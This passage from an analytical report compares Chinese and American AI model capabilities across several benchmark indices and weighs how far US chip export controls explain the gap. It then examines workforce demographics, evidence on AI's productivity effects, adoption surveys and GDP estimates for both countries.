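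Moonshot and Alibaba can be compared more fairly, because Moonshot trained K3 on Alibaba's cluster and Alibaba's Qwen team had access to similar resources. K3 still outperforms the Qwen models on important tests. Differences in skill between Chinese laboratories can therefore matter as much as a considerable difference in chips, which makes it hard to infer the effect of the controls from any one model.

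## Comparisons over time: model scores and research activity

Comparisons over time can show whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones or falling further behind. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, and estimates published in 2026 range from little more than a month to about nine months.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea as the scale by Ho and colleagues described earlier. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope:

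expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. With a hypothetical slope of 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty would score 73% and a model five points below it would score 27%. A computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match models' actual scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

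Epoch AI converts points into months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last time the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American score was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. China was therefore five months behind on 20 April.

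Epoch AI estimated how far Chinese models lagged behind US models on each day from 2023 to late 2025. The lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The simple formula in the theory section also gives a lag of about seven months for a sevenfold gap in compute, but other causes could produce the same lag.

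The gap on any single day is much less certain than the average. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6's score between 148 and 159. A score of 148 would have put the model more than eight months behind, while 159 would have put it ahead of every American model then on sale.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader has been moving. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but by eight points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because the leading American score jumped from about 150 to 157 between November 2025 and February 2026, so a few months' delay meant a large difference in capability. (This comparison is a reasonable stand-in for China and the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight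 and the leading American ones are closed.)

### Hidden questions and public votes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in spring 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used the same statistical method without the slopes, on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4-Pro matched models that were only two months old.

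The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4-Pro was six or seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the two public tests and more than 30 points behind on the two that were not public. Developers can practise for public tests, and some of the questions may end up in their training data. They also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. Another possible reason for the larger gap is that V4-Pro is worse at long, difficult tasks such as those in PortBench, which involve rewriting whole programs in another language.

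CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so CAISI has some institutional interest in finding that China is behind. But it did not say that the gap was growing, and its next estimate of the gap was smaller.

At the other extreme, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at only 2.7% on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Such percentages mean very little. Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500, and a 400-point lead gives a model 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. A 2.7% gap is then 40 points, and the American model wins about 56% of the votes. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win about 56% of the votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

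Other percentages in the press have similar problems. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), in ChinaTechNews, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave around 3% in October. These figures suggest that Chinese models were catching up on whatever the tests measured, but they can't be converted into a lead in months.

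User votes are commercially relevant. Most people ask questions that several models answer well, and a slightly weaker model may suit them better if it is cheaper or faster. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), weeks after its release because it was quick and simple to run. A country can therefore be close behind in the everyday AI market and much further behind on the hardest tasks.

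### From GLM-5.2 to MiniMax-M4

Chinese models gained ground in mid-2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

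Kimi K3 followed in July. It did better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026), 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none was a serious test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

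The same post put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, where its preliminary score of 155.5 combined tests by Epoch AI and Moonshot. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. The ECI gives more credit for success on difficult benchmarks. The longer estimate is more convincing for overall capability, although K3 may well have been only weeks behind for many programmers.

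All these lags are measured back to when American models first reached China's current level. The post also estimated how long China would take to reach the current American level, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, to a limited group in April 2026. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it around March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because American scores on the ECI were rising faster than Chinese ones.

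Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how the gap had widened again by the end of the year. In January the best Chinese model was four points behind the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index. After Artificial Analysis redesigned the index in late October, the gap was 12 points. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top American score from 58 to 65. The best Chinese score rose by only one point, to 47, with MiniMax-M4, which the Shanghai company MiniMax released on 3 December. The gap was then 18 points.

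The gap's increase from four to 12 points is hard to interpret because the index changed. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests with unpublished questions or answers, up from 45%. Four complex agentic tasks, which overlap with that group, account for 55%. On one of them, in which a model does scientific research by itself, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. Chinese models may have fallen further behind during the year, or the old index may have understated a gap that already existed.

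The increase from 12 to 18 points was measured on a single version of the index, so a change of version does not explain it. But it took little more than a month, during which the American companies released several major models, and one strong Chinese release could reverse part of it. Projections from such trends are unreliable. In July, extending the trend lines on the old index put Chinese models in the lead in late 2027.

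The estimates for 2023 to 2026 compare as follows:

| Source and measure | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best at each date, 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, five subject areas | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, cyber only | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, preliminary ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
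| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Huxiu, redesigned Artificial Analysis index | MiniMax-M4, December 2026 | 18 points |

By most of the broad measures, China was four to eight months behind the United States through the summer of 2026. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months. A nine-month lag would still be within the range of lags since 2023.

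China's price advantage has also shrunk. In the spring, CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks. In December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01, according to Huxiu. Scarce chips could have contributed, but so could inefficient models.

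### How developers, researchers and suppliers responded

If the controls affected Chinese AI, they should also have changed what people in the field worked on. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They counted how often developers "forked" repositories, or made their own copies to modify, in the weeks around four American policy decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

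Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week among developers assigned to China and by 0.012 among those assigned to the United States. The Chinese increase is one extra copy a week for every seven repositories. Jin and colleagues also tracked repositories unrelated to language models to check whether Chinese developers had become more active overall. The difference between the countries was largest around the export rules that directly restricted computing power.

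The study infers each developer's country from the time of the fork, because it has no direct record of location. It assigns forks made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the study does too, 18 of the 24 hours count as Chinese, including the working day in Europe and India and the morning on the American east coast. The "Chinese" figure would then include many forks by developers in other countries.

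The choice of events is another reason to treat the result as suggestive at best. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories and research, so it is a poor test of export controls. The December 2024 rule came out in the same month as DeepSeek-V3, whose release probably made developers keener to copy language-model code regardless of US policy.

Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in papers about using less compute, for example by compressing models or speeding up inference. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares. If both countries devoted 10% of their AI papers to efficiency, and China's total grew from 1,000 to 3,000 while America's grew from 1,000 to 1,500, China would gain 150 efficiency papers on the United States without any change in its priorities. Chinese AI publishing grew very fast in this period. The finding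 fits the accounts of DeepSeek and other developers short of memory and fast links, but it would be stronger if efficiency had also become a larger share of Chinese research.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, studies American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the rules did not target, and showed no sign of a matching shift to partners in the United States or allied countries. They lost about $130 billion in stock-market value in total, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The study covers controls on many technologies, not just AI chips. It is good evidence that export controls cost American companies money and had effects beyond the official targets, but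 it does not measure how much the controls slowed China.

### Self-reliance

Critics of the controls often argue that they pushed China to build its own chips sooner. Some support comes from *Mapping US–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024), which Jin and colleagues cite for the finding that such restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. However, patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, so a patent-based study published in 2024 can reflect little of the response to the October 2022 rule.

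The usual reply is that China's industrial policy came before the 2022 controls. China's 2016–2020 science and technology plan named technological self-reliance as a national priority, and so did the general five-year plan adopted in 2021. The earlier plan is better evidence, because the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei by 2021. The Chinese government would very probably have spent heavily on chips even without the 2022 controls.

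That reply shows that the controls did not create the goal, but they could still have sped up progress towards it. A Chinese internet company that could buy any Nvidia chip had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Once the controls barred sales of the best Nvidia chips to China, Huawei gained customers, revenue and engineers who learned to use its products. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory had the opposite effect, because they made it harder for Huawei to produce what those customers wanted.

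The share of its chips that China makes itself is a poor measure of how export controls affect its total supply of compute. Suppose a country obtains 100 units of compute a year, 20 of them from chips made at home. Controls then cut its imports from 80 units to 24, while domestic production rises from 20 to 36. The domestic share has tripled to 60%, but the country now gets only 60 units in total, 40% less than before.

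The controls plausibly sped up the development and use of Chinese chips while reducing the total compute available to Chinese developers. Huawei's growth relied partly on foreign parts, and it is unknown how much of that growth would have happened without the controls.

### Why the gap does not measure the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how China would have done without them, which can't be observed. Comparing China with its own past is also difficult, because Epoch AI's scores begin in January 2023, three months after the first general rule. They can't show whether the gap between American and Chinese models widened when the controls arrived. A steady gap of seven months could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they kept China from closing it.

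Other companies show that access to chips does not guarantee a good model. France's Mistral and America's Meta could buy any Nvidia chip they could afford. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 in April, but DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 139.3 in January. Models trained with very different amounts of compute can also get similar scores. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times its estimate for a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released two weeks later, yet the Qwen3 model scored less than two points lower.

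The timing of the controls also makes their effect hard to measure. Because Chinese companies stockpiled chips and memory, a rule from 2022 may have had little effect until 2025 or later, by which time there were several newer rules. Smuggling and foreign rentals, which made up about half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, weakened the controls further. Measured gaps can at most show the effect of the controls as the United States enforced them, which may be much smaller than the effect of the same rules without these loopholes.

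Chinese developers also have less money. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026, after a year with revenue of $105 million. This valuation was about what the hardware in xAI's original Colossus cost, so Z.ai could not have bought such a cluster even if the United States had allowed it. By July its value had risen to $65 billion, so money had become less of a constraint for at least one company. DeepSeek's founder said his company was short of chips, not money. The two constraints are connected, because investors may hesitate to fund a company that can't get chips.

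Distillation probably makes the gap look smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Republican chairmen behind the report want tighter restrictions, and the extent of the copying is disputed. But if the claim is even partly right, Chinese models would have scored lower without American ones to learn from, and the scores understate how much the chip shortage held them back. A crackdown on distillation in late 2026 would then widen the gap even if the supply of chips stayed the same. Ahmed's article lists that crackdown alongside the export controls and the state of Chinese chips and software, and test scores cannot separate the effects of the three.

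The gap also depends on when American companies release models and how they do research. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its public announcement, so comparisons of release dates miss part of the lead. Huxiu links the recent widening of the gap to AI that helps build AI. The share of Anthropic's model-development tasks led by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That advantage comes partly from plentiful chips and partly from already having better models.

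### A more informative test

The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a better chance to measure an effect because it hits some Chinese developers harder than others. Companies that rent large numbers of chips abroad could lose them, while companies that own their chips or use Huawei's should feel little direct effect. A researcher could calculate:

effect = change in scores of developers that rent abroad − change in scores of other Chinese developers

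If the first group gained six points over the following year and the second gained ten, the estimated effect would be minus four points. Capital shortages, changes in Chinese policy and a crackdown on distillation would cancel out as long as they affected both groups equally.

The researcher would need to know how many chips each company rented and owned before the rule. Cloud providers and BIS are in the best position to find this out. The two groups would also need to have been improving at similar rates before the rule. Some companies may have prepared for it, because Congress had been debating a similar bill. Open-weight models further complicate the comparison because rivals can learn from them. A company that lost its chips could still benefit from the progress of one that kept them, and the calculation would then understate the damage.

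The tests should include unpublished questions hard enough that no model comes close to a perfect score, and every model should take the same version. A good study would also record how many tokens each company served, what it charged and how often it released new models, because a company that loses half its chips might maintain the quality of its best model by turning away customers, raising prices or running fewer experiments.

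## Data on population, productivity and AI adoption

The value of China's larger population depends on how many people can work, how much each of them produces and how much AI changes their output. Demographers can forecast the number of workers fairly well for the next 25 years. Economists have good measurements of AI's effects on particular groups of workers, but weaker ones for whole economies and hardly any that measure both countries in the same way.

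### The number of workers

The table uses the United Nations' 2024 population projections, in millions. Statistics Times (2024) reproduces the totals and the 2025 age groups. The working-age figures for 2050 come from Weinberg's *China has a major working-age population advantage through at least 2075*. The 2035 figures are the number of people aged 5 to 54 in 2025, not adjusted for deaths or migration.

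| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2025 | 1,416 | 347 | 4.1 |
| Total, 2035 | 1,373 | 363 | 3.8 |
| Total, 2050 | 1,260 | 381 | 3.3 |
| Ages 15–64, 2025 | 987 | 224 | 4.4 |
| Ages 15–64, 2035 | 947 | 223 | 4.3 |
| Ages 15–64, 2050 | 745 | 232 | 3.2 |

China's advantage in workers hardly changes by 2035, even though its population is already shrinking. Between 2025 and 2035, about 171 million Chinese children turn 15 and 210 million people turn 65. The larger losses come later. China has 5.6 times as many people aged 55 to 59 as the United States, but only 2.6 times as many children under five.

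Most of the people who will be of working age in 2050 are already alive. China had 685 million people under 40 in 2025, equal to 92% of its projected 2050 workforce before subtracting deaths. The American figure is 176 million, or 76%. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, notes that every native-born American who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive. The rest of the American workforce will be immigrants and people born in the next decade, so the American projection is less certain than the Chinese one.

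Forecasts of the United States population differ. Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that it will reach 364 million in 2056 and then shrink, with deaths exceeding births from 2030. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) projects 371.5 million for 2056, and the UN projects 385 million for 2055. Much depends on immigration. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that net immigration fell to 410,000 in 2025 but assumes an average of 1.2 million a year from 2037 to 2056. If net immigration stayed at the 2025 level over those two decades, the country would have about 16 million fewer people, not counting the children those immigrants would have had. Fortune (2026) reports that the office's February outlook halved its forecast of population growth for the next decade, which means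 2.4 million fewer people of working age.

For China, the uncertainty is mainly about births. They fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (BOFIT, 2026). Official figures in Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) show a small rise in 2024, the year of the dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. Asialink's *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* projects that the number of women aged 20 to 34, who have 85% of Chinese babies, will drop from 105 million in 2025 to 58 million by 2050. If births fell in proportion, there would be about 4.4 million in 2050.

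Forecasts of China's population have tended to be too optimistic. An older Economist Intelligence Unit forecast, described in the South China Morning Post's *China population*, predicted a fall of only 20 million by 2035. The UN projection implies a fall of 43 million from 2025 to 2035. Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now* estimates a fall of nearly 60 million, assuming births stay at the 2025 level and deaths rise to about 15 million a year as the baby boomers of the 1950s die. China's state planners expect a decline of 0.2% a year, or about 28 million in a decade.

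These differences matter little for the workforce in 2035, because no child born now will be 15 by then. The effect is still moderate in 2050, when each million fewer births a year until 2035 would reduce China's working-age population by about 10 million people, or 1.3%. Projections for later in the century are much less reliable. Weinberg projects 468 million people of working age in China and 235 million in the United States in 2075. INED's *Projections by countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, puts the total populations in 2100 at 633 million and 421 million, though most of those people's parents have not been born.

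### Ageing and retirement

The United States is still older than China by some measures. *Population, Power, and Security*, by Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues, counts 28.5 older people for every 100 of working age in the United States and 21.4 in China, and projects that China will overtake the United States in 2036. Rhodium Group calculates that China will go from 4.4 working people per elderly person in 2024 to 2.8 in 2035. The Chinese government spent 2.9 trillion yuan in 2025, a tenth of its general budget, to cover deficits in the social security funds. These figures already give some basis to Rogoff's worry about a population that the state must care for.

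China could delay the decline of its workforce by raising the retirement age. Its official statistics define working age as 16 to 59, because people there have retired unusually early. By that definition, 851 million people were of working age at the end of 2025, 6.6 million fewer than a year earlier. A reform that began in 2025 is gradually raising the retirement age from 60 to 63 for men, and from 50 to 55 or from 55 to 58 for women. RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) simulates the reform and finds that the number of people below retirement age stays roughly flat until the mid-2030s. In 2035 it is 48 million higher than without the reform. However, people in their late fifties may not find or keep jobs, and RAND names AI as one of the factors that will affect the benefit.

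### Workers still in farming

China could also raise output by using its existing workers better. The 23% of Chinese workers in agriculture whom Weinberg counts produce little. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, farming, forestry and fishing accounted for 6.7% of GDP in 2025. Dividing one share by the other gives:

output per farm worker ÷ average output per worker = 6.7% ÷ 23% = 0.29

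Workers in the rest of the economy produce about 1.21 times the average, or four times as much as farm workers. If a tenth of the whole workforce left farming and became as productive as other workers, GDP would rise by about 9%:

0.10 × (1.21 − 0.29) = 0.09

The United States has so few farm workers that it would gain almost nothing this way. But 9% is probably near the upper end for China. Montoya and colleagues note that the rural population is disproportionately old and that the *hukou* system still restricts movement. A 58-year-old farmer is unlikely to become an average factory or office worker.

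### Measured effects of AI on productivity

Experiments give the clearest evidence of how AI affects individual workers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, and compares agents who had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

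In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, which is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

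Productivity gains from AI also tend to be smaller for a whole company than on particular tasks. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed practically no effect on earnings or hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that over 80% of firms saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

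AI's effect on productivity is at best faint in national statistics. In 2025 the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who survey American workers about generative AI, reported through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that it was saving about 1.6% of all working hours. American labour productivity had grown by about 2.2% a year since late 2022, compared with 1.4% between 2015 and 2019. AI could account for some of that acceleration, but productivity growth also varies a good deal for other reasons.

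AI's effect is even harder to find in China's figures, because productivity there was already growing fast as people moved out of farming and companies bought better equipment. Output in telecommunications, software and IT services grew 11.1% in 2025. The sector makes up 5% of GDP, so it contributed about half a percentage point to the economy's growth of 5%. AI can't have directly contributed more than that through this sector, and most of the half point surely came from ordinary software and telecoms. The effects of AI used in factories or hospitals would appear in the figures for those sectors, mixed with everything else that changed there.

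The customer-support study suggests one way AI could help China catch up. If less skilled workers gain more from AI, a country with lower average productivity might too. Suppose AI raised output per worker by 30% in China and 15% in the United States. Chinese output per employed person would then rise from 31% of the American level at purchasing power parity (PPP) to 35%. But new employees in an American call centre are not much like Chinese workers in general, many of whom do manual jobs in which a chatbot is of little use.

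### Who uses AI

Surveys of individuals come closest to comparing AI use in the two countries. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, reported 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in August 2025 that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI.

The Chinese figure, 43% of the population, is lower than the American one, but the two are not directly comparable because the American survey leaves out children and the elderly, who use AI less. If all 602 million Chinese users were between 16 and 59, they would make up 71% of that age group. Some users are younger or older, so the true share is lower, and it could be above or below the American figure. The two surveys also ask about use differently, and neither figure separates people who tried a chatbot once from people who work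 with one all day.

Surveys of firms give different estimates of AI adoption even within one country. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to about 17%, and it has risen further since. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of executives, found that about 70% of firms used AI, although the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

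Survey results depend on the size of the firms sampled as much as on the wording of the question. Many Chinese industrial statistics cover only enterprises "above designated size", which for manufacturers means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. Suppose that in both countries 40% of large firms and 10% of small ones use AI, and that one firm in 20 is large. A survey of large firms in one country would report 40% and a survey of all firms in the other would report 11.5%, even though adoption is the same in both. A fair comparison would need to put the same question to firms of the same size in the same industries, and weight the answers by employment so that firms with more workers count for more.

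*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to a House committee, describes China's emphasis on adoption as "paying off". Its evidence includes total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where Chinese models have overtaken American ones. But developers anywhere can download an open-weight model, and Chan's examples of users include Airbnb, an American company. Downloads therefore measure the reach of Chinese AI companies better than the use of AI by Chinese workers.

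### Estimates of the effect on GDP

Since the national statistics show so little, economists build estimates from the bottom up. They begin with exposure, the share of an economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and multiply:

gain in productivity = share of tasks exposed × share of those where firms adopt AI × cost saving

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known example. It takes about 20% of American work as exposed and assumes that automating 23% of that will be profitable within ten years. Experiments suggested a saving of 27% in labour costs on such tasks, or about 15% of total costs, since labour is a little over half of them:

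0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

That is the total gain over a decade. Other estimates are much higher because they assume faster adoption or larger savings. *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, OECD, 2025) finds that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over ten years. Gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, mainly because those countries have smaller finance and IT sectors and are assumed to adopt AI more slowly.

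The same reasoning applies to China, although it is not in the G7. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI. A later IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), also accounted for countries' readiness to use AI and their access to data and technology, including chips. It concluded that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. China is far readier to use AI than a low-income country, but its advantage in access to chips is smaller.

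The simplified example below shows how the method treats farming and manufacturing. The exposure figures are invented, the Chinese shares of GDP are official, and the American shares are approximate.

| | Assumed exposure | Share of Chinese GDP | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Industry and construction | 10% | 36% | 18% |
| Services | 30% | 58% | 81% |
| **Average exposure** | | **21%** | **26%** |
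| **Gain with 40% adoption and a 25% saving** | | **2.1%** | **2.6%** |

China gains about a fifth less than the United States solely because services make up a smaller share of its economy. It could make up the difference by adopting AI in 49% of exposed tasks instead of 40%. The difference would also nearly disappear if robots with better AI raised exposure in industry from 10% to 30%, because average exposure would then be 28% in China and 30% in the United States. Progress in robotics may therefore matter more for an economy like China's than further improvement in chatbots.

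The method has well-known weaknesses. Researchers usually judge exposure by what AI can do at the time of writing, and Acemoglu's inputs describe the models of 2023. The formula counts only the savings from using AI for existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. It also assumes that AI can be used wherever it is profitable, which may not be true in a country short of chips.

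### Do ageing countries automate faster?

If a shortage of workers leads companies to automate, automation could partly offset the effects of China's ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) tested this in *Demographics and Automation*. Their theory is that middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in factories, so when a country has fewer of them, these workers' wages rise and machines become more attractive.

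Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth of industrial robots across 52 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the change in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. They also predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates decades earlier, which recent events could not have influenced, because something else, such as economic success, might cause both ageing and automation. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand workers, while the average country added about 3. Ageing alone accounted for roughly a third of the differences in robot growth between countries.

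Based on UN age groups and Rhodium Group's estimate of deaths, China's ratio of people aged 55 and over to those aged 20 to 54 will rise from about 61% in 2025 to about 75% in 2035. If robot adoption rises with aging at its historical rate, this 14-point increase would mean 1.3 more robots per thousand workers.

China is already adding robots much faster than this. Its factories produced 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28% more than the year before and about one for every thousand people employed. Some were exported. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 295,000 installations in China in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. China installed about twice as many per person employed as the United States did. Ageing probably contributes, but the size of China's manufacturing sector, falling robot prices and government support are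 likely to matter more.

Industrial robots also differ from the AI that needs large numbers of advanced chips. Most repeat programmed movements, and a country under export controls can still install hundreds of thousands of them. They can replace missing factory workers, but not nurses, teachers or programmers. *Demographics and Automation* does not show whether an ageing country would also adopt language models faster, since people of all ages do office work.

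### The AI Plus plan

China's government explicitly aims for wide use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which sets a target penetration rate for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also calls for an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Chan lists manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services among the areas covered, and says that policymakers want a general-purpose technology for these sectors, not artificial general intelligence. Chan attributes this focus to a shortage of computing power and capital as well as Beijing's preferences.

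Progress is difficult to judge because the plan does not define penetration. If it means the share of people who use generative AI, China was at 43% at the end of 2025. That share had risen by about 25 percentage points in a year, so China could plausibly reach 70% on time. If phones with built-in AI features count, the target may be easy to meet, but meeting it would be weak evidence about productivity. A target for hours of work saved, or for the share of business tasks done with AI, would be more informative, but progress would be much harder to measure.

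The government is also paying for robots that can do more than repeat movements. Chan describes a $138 billion national venture fund with "embodied AI" among its main targets, and local laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That is under 1% of China's industrial robot output. Some uses Chan mentions, such as work on car assembly lines, are still experiments.

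### What the population data imply for GDP

The demographic data do settle part of Weinberg's argument. China will have more than three times as many people of working age as the United States until 2050, unless something far outside the normal range of forecasts happens. To match American GDP, a Chinese person of working age has to produce this share of what an American produces:

2025: 224 ÷ 987 = 23%
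2050: 232 ÷ 745 = 31%

China's output per person is about 31% of America's at purchasing power parity (PPP). If that ratio stayed the same, China's economy would go from 1.37 times the size of America's today to about the same size by 2050. At market exchange rates, China's output per person is only about 15% of America's, and that ratio would have to double for the two economies to be the same size in 2050. Ageing therefore raises the productivity China needs to match America's economy, but not to an implausible level. For China's economy to be twice the size of America's, its output per person would have to reach 62% of America's.

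Nearly all the data on AI describe tools that assist workers, so they cannot settle the remaining questions. If AI made every employed person 15% more productive, as it did the customer-support agents, China would gain the equivalent of 109 million workers and the United States 25 million. Such tools multiply the advantage of the larger population, provided there are enough chips to serve everyone. An AI system that handles customers' calls without an agent adds output in proportion to the chips running it, and the crossover between AI workers and population depends on systems of this kind.

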